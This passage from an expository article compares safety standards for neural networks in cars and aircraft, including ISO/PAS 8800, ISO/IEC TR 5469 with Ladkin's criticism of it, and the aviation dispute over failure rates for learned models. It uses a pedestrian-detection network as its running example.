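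A few lines of ordinary code can catch some of the network's errors. The squares of a sine and a cosine must add up to 1, so the code can reject the outputs 0.6 and 0.3. The outputs 0.6 and 0.8 pass this check but may still describe the wrong angle. For errors that pass the check, developers need evidence about the network itself.

ISO/PAS 8800 approaches that evidence through properties such as robustness, the network's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy or the surroundings change. Scholz and colleagues describe a chain in which a weakness in development, such as incomplete training data, leads to poor robustness and then to wrong outputs on the road. For example, if the team had recorded its motor data only in a cool laboratory, the network might be unreliable when the motor is hot. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance for each link, from managing data sets and testing models to measures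 during operation and the final safety argument.

Scholz and colleagues explain this choice by saying that the insufficiencies of AI systems often lack "a clear deterministic cause". The errors of a frozen network are still systematic in the sense of ISO 26262, not random, but it is unclear which development decision led to a wrong angle. ISO/PAS 8800 mainly changes how engineers look for the cause, by having them examine properties of the whole network instead of looking for a faulty line, as a code reviewer would.

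Any numerical target for the network must come from outside this process. According to Nolte and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole system and derived requirements from it. The standard requires a traceable connection between those requirements and the work on the network, but gives no specific method for making it. For example, a vehicle requirement might allow one late detection in a million encounters, while the team that trains the network measures recall on single images, so someone has to convert one into the other. Nolte and colleagues cite other researchers who see an urgent need for work on this connection.

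ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both still apply after a vehicle is sold. Scholz and colleagues say that both standards emphasise monitoring performance in the field and managing changes in the inputs, and that developers must reassess their safety assumptions when they update a model. Nolte and colleagues add that a manufacturer with a good safety culture would be able to ground its whole fleet in severe cases. Unlike the field record of a hardware part, field monitoring of a model mainly shows when road conditions have moved away from those in the tests.

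This guidance also fits frozen networks best. Under ISO/PAS 8800, systems that keep learning after release can be subject to "other requirements", as Nolte and colleagues report.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and Ladkin's criticism

In January 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI for industry in general. Germany adopted it as a national document in July 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin warns that this difference matters less outside the standards committees, because courts and other organisations may treat even guidance as the profession's view of good practice.

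The report divides an AI component into a model, which holds the information needed for the task, and an algorithm, which uses the model and the current input to produce a result. In the pedestrian network, the weights would be the model and the inference program the algorithm. Ladkin quotes the report as saying that engineers can often handle the algorithm with the existing principles of IEC 61508, much like other software. This matches the earlier finding that the methods of Part 6 work for the inference program but reveal little about the weights.

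Ladkin argues that the scheme does not describe AI components in general. His counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network adjusted the control commands, so that a pilot could fly normally even if battle damage had disabled some control surfaces. The controller receives information and sends commands to the aircraft, rather than querying a model of the world and returning a prediction.

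The difference in outputs is a weaker objection than Ladkin suggests, because the passage he quotes mentions a prediction only as an example of what an algorithm might produce. His stronger objection is that the learned part of the adaptive controller decides what the aircraft does, so nobody could assess the controller as they would a software library. He also finds that the report does not define "model" or "algorithm", although its whole scheme depends on them, and that the IEC's own vocabulary contains two competing definitions of "algorithm".

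These criticisms apply less to the pedestrian network, which fits the division into weights and inference program quite well, than they would to a network that steers the car directly.

Ladkin proposes identifying the questions that the rest of the system uses the model to answer, then checking whether the model's answers are accurate. He calls a subject "vague" if questions about it have no definite answer in the real world. He thinks a model of a vague subject can still be accurate, such as a network that flags suspicious areas in a medical scan. Its accuracy then has to be judged by experience and by agreement with experts and outcomes.

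For a pedestrian detector, this comes close to measuring how often the detector is wrong on the inputs it will receive. Ladkin does not say how accurate a model must be for a given level of risk, which he calls the big question. The same paper describes using statistical methods to evaluate safety-related software as controversial. An engineer who follows his proposal would therefore have a measurement that many assessors may hesitate to accept.

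ISO and IEC planned the ISO/IEC 22440 series as the successor to the technical report TR 5469, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Assessors could check a product against the requirements part, which they cannot do with TR 5469.

### Failure rates for learned models in aviation

Aviation faced the question of failure rates more directly. In August 2023, Pai described two committees, SAE G-34 in the United States and EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe, as split over it. They were jointly writing ARP6983, also numbered ED-324, a standard for developing aircraft products that contain AI. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service, as the pedestrian network does.

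The committees wanted regulators to accept the standard as a way to show compliance, and they were trying to align it with a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to Pai, the proposed second issue of that paper accepted failure modes as well as failure rates for learned models, and he objected that this contradicted the agency's position on software.

Failure modes are the easier part to defend. They are the ways a component can go wrong, and developers can list missed pedestrians, false alarms and misplaced bounding boxes without estimating how often each occurs. The list helps engineers identify which errors are dangerous. Conventional software can also fail in several recognisable ways, so it is hard to see why only learned models should have failure modes.

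Pai is right that it would be inconsistent to treat a frozen model and a conventional program differently in principle, because both have a failure rate in the same sense. EASA could still defend treating them differently on practical grounds. An engineer can measure that a sign detector misses one image in 100, but cannot measure the failure rate of a flight control program that is supposed to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. The agency could require a measured failure rate where errors are frequent enough to count, and rely on the development process where they are not.

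It also matters whether the failure rate applies to the learned model or to the larger unit that contains it. EASA's paper introduced the "ML constituent", a unit that contains one or more learned models and corresponds to what aircraft engineers call an item. If the constituent also includes a tracker that bridges gaps between images, its failure rate can be far lower than that of the model inside. A limit on the model's failure rate would be easier to test, but it would include some errors that have no effect, so a limit on the constituent's rate would better reflect the danger to the aircraft.

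### What each document takes from either side

None of these documents belongs wholly to one approach. The table lists each duty under the approach it resembles. "Hardware side" therefore means that the duty involves measuring and limiting the errors that remain, not that the document classifies a neural network as hardware.

| Document | Duties from the software side | Duties from the hardware side |
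|---|---|---|
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61, with the blueprint from Putzer and Wozniak | Follow a defined process, trace requirements as far as the data, verify each phase | Report the uncertainty that remains in the finished component |
| ISO 21448 | Find gaps in the specification and conditions that trigger errors, then improve the design | Set a tolerable level of risk and test against a numerical target |
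| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manage the data, verify the model, build a safety argument, reassess after changes | Monitor performance in the field and meet any numerical requirement derived for the system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Apply IEC 61508 principles to the program that runs the model, as guidance only | No binding duty |
| EASA's concept paper, as Pai described it in 2023 | Meet objectives for development, with which the joint standard aims to align | Consider failure modes and failure rates of learned models |
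| ARP6983/ED-324, as Pai described it in 2023 | Follow guidance on process assurance | Disputed within the committees |

A team that builds a pedestrian network for a car has to apply several of these standards at once. ISO 26262 applies to the chip and the inference program, ISO 21448 to the dangerous errors that occur when both work correctly, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the data and the training. Scholz and colleagues find little guidance on how to combine them and warn of duplicated work and inconsistent results. They propose arranging all three along the V-shaped process of ISO 26262, with added stages for designing and verifying the AI system and its components. The team would then list a missed pedestrian in the rain once and assign each possible cause to the standard that covers it, with a flipped bit going to Part 5 of ISO 26262, a race condition to Part 6, and a shortage of rainy images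 to ISO/PAS 8800.
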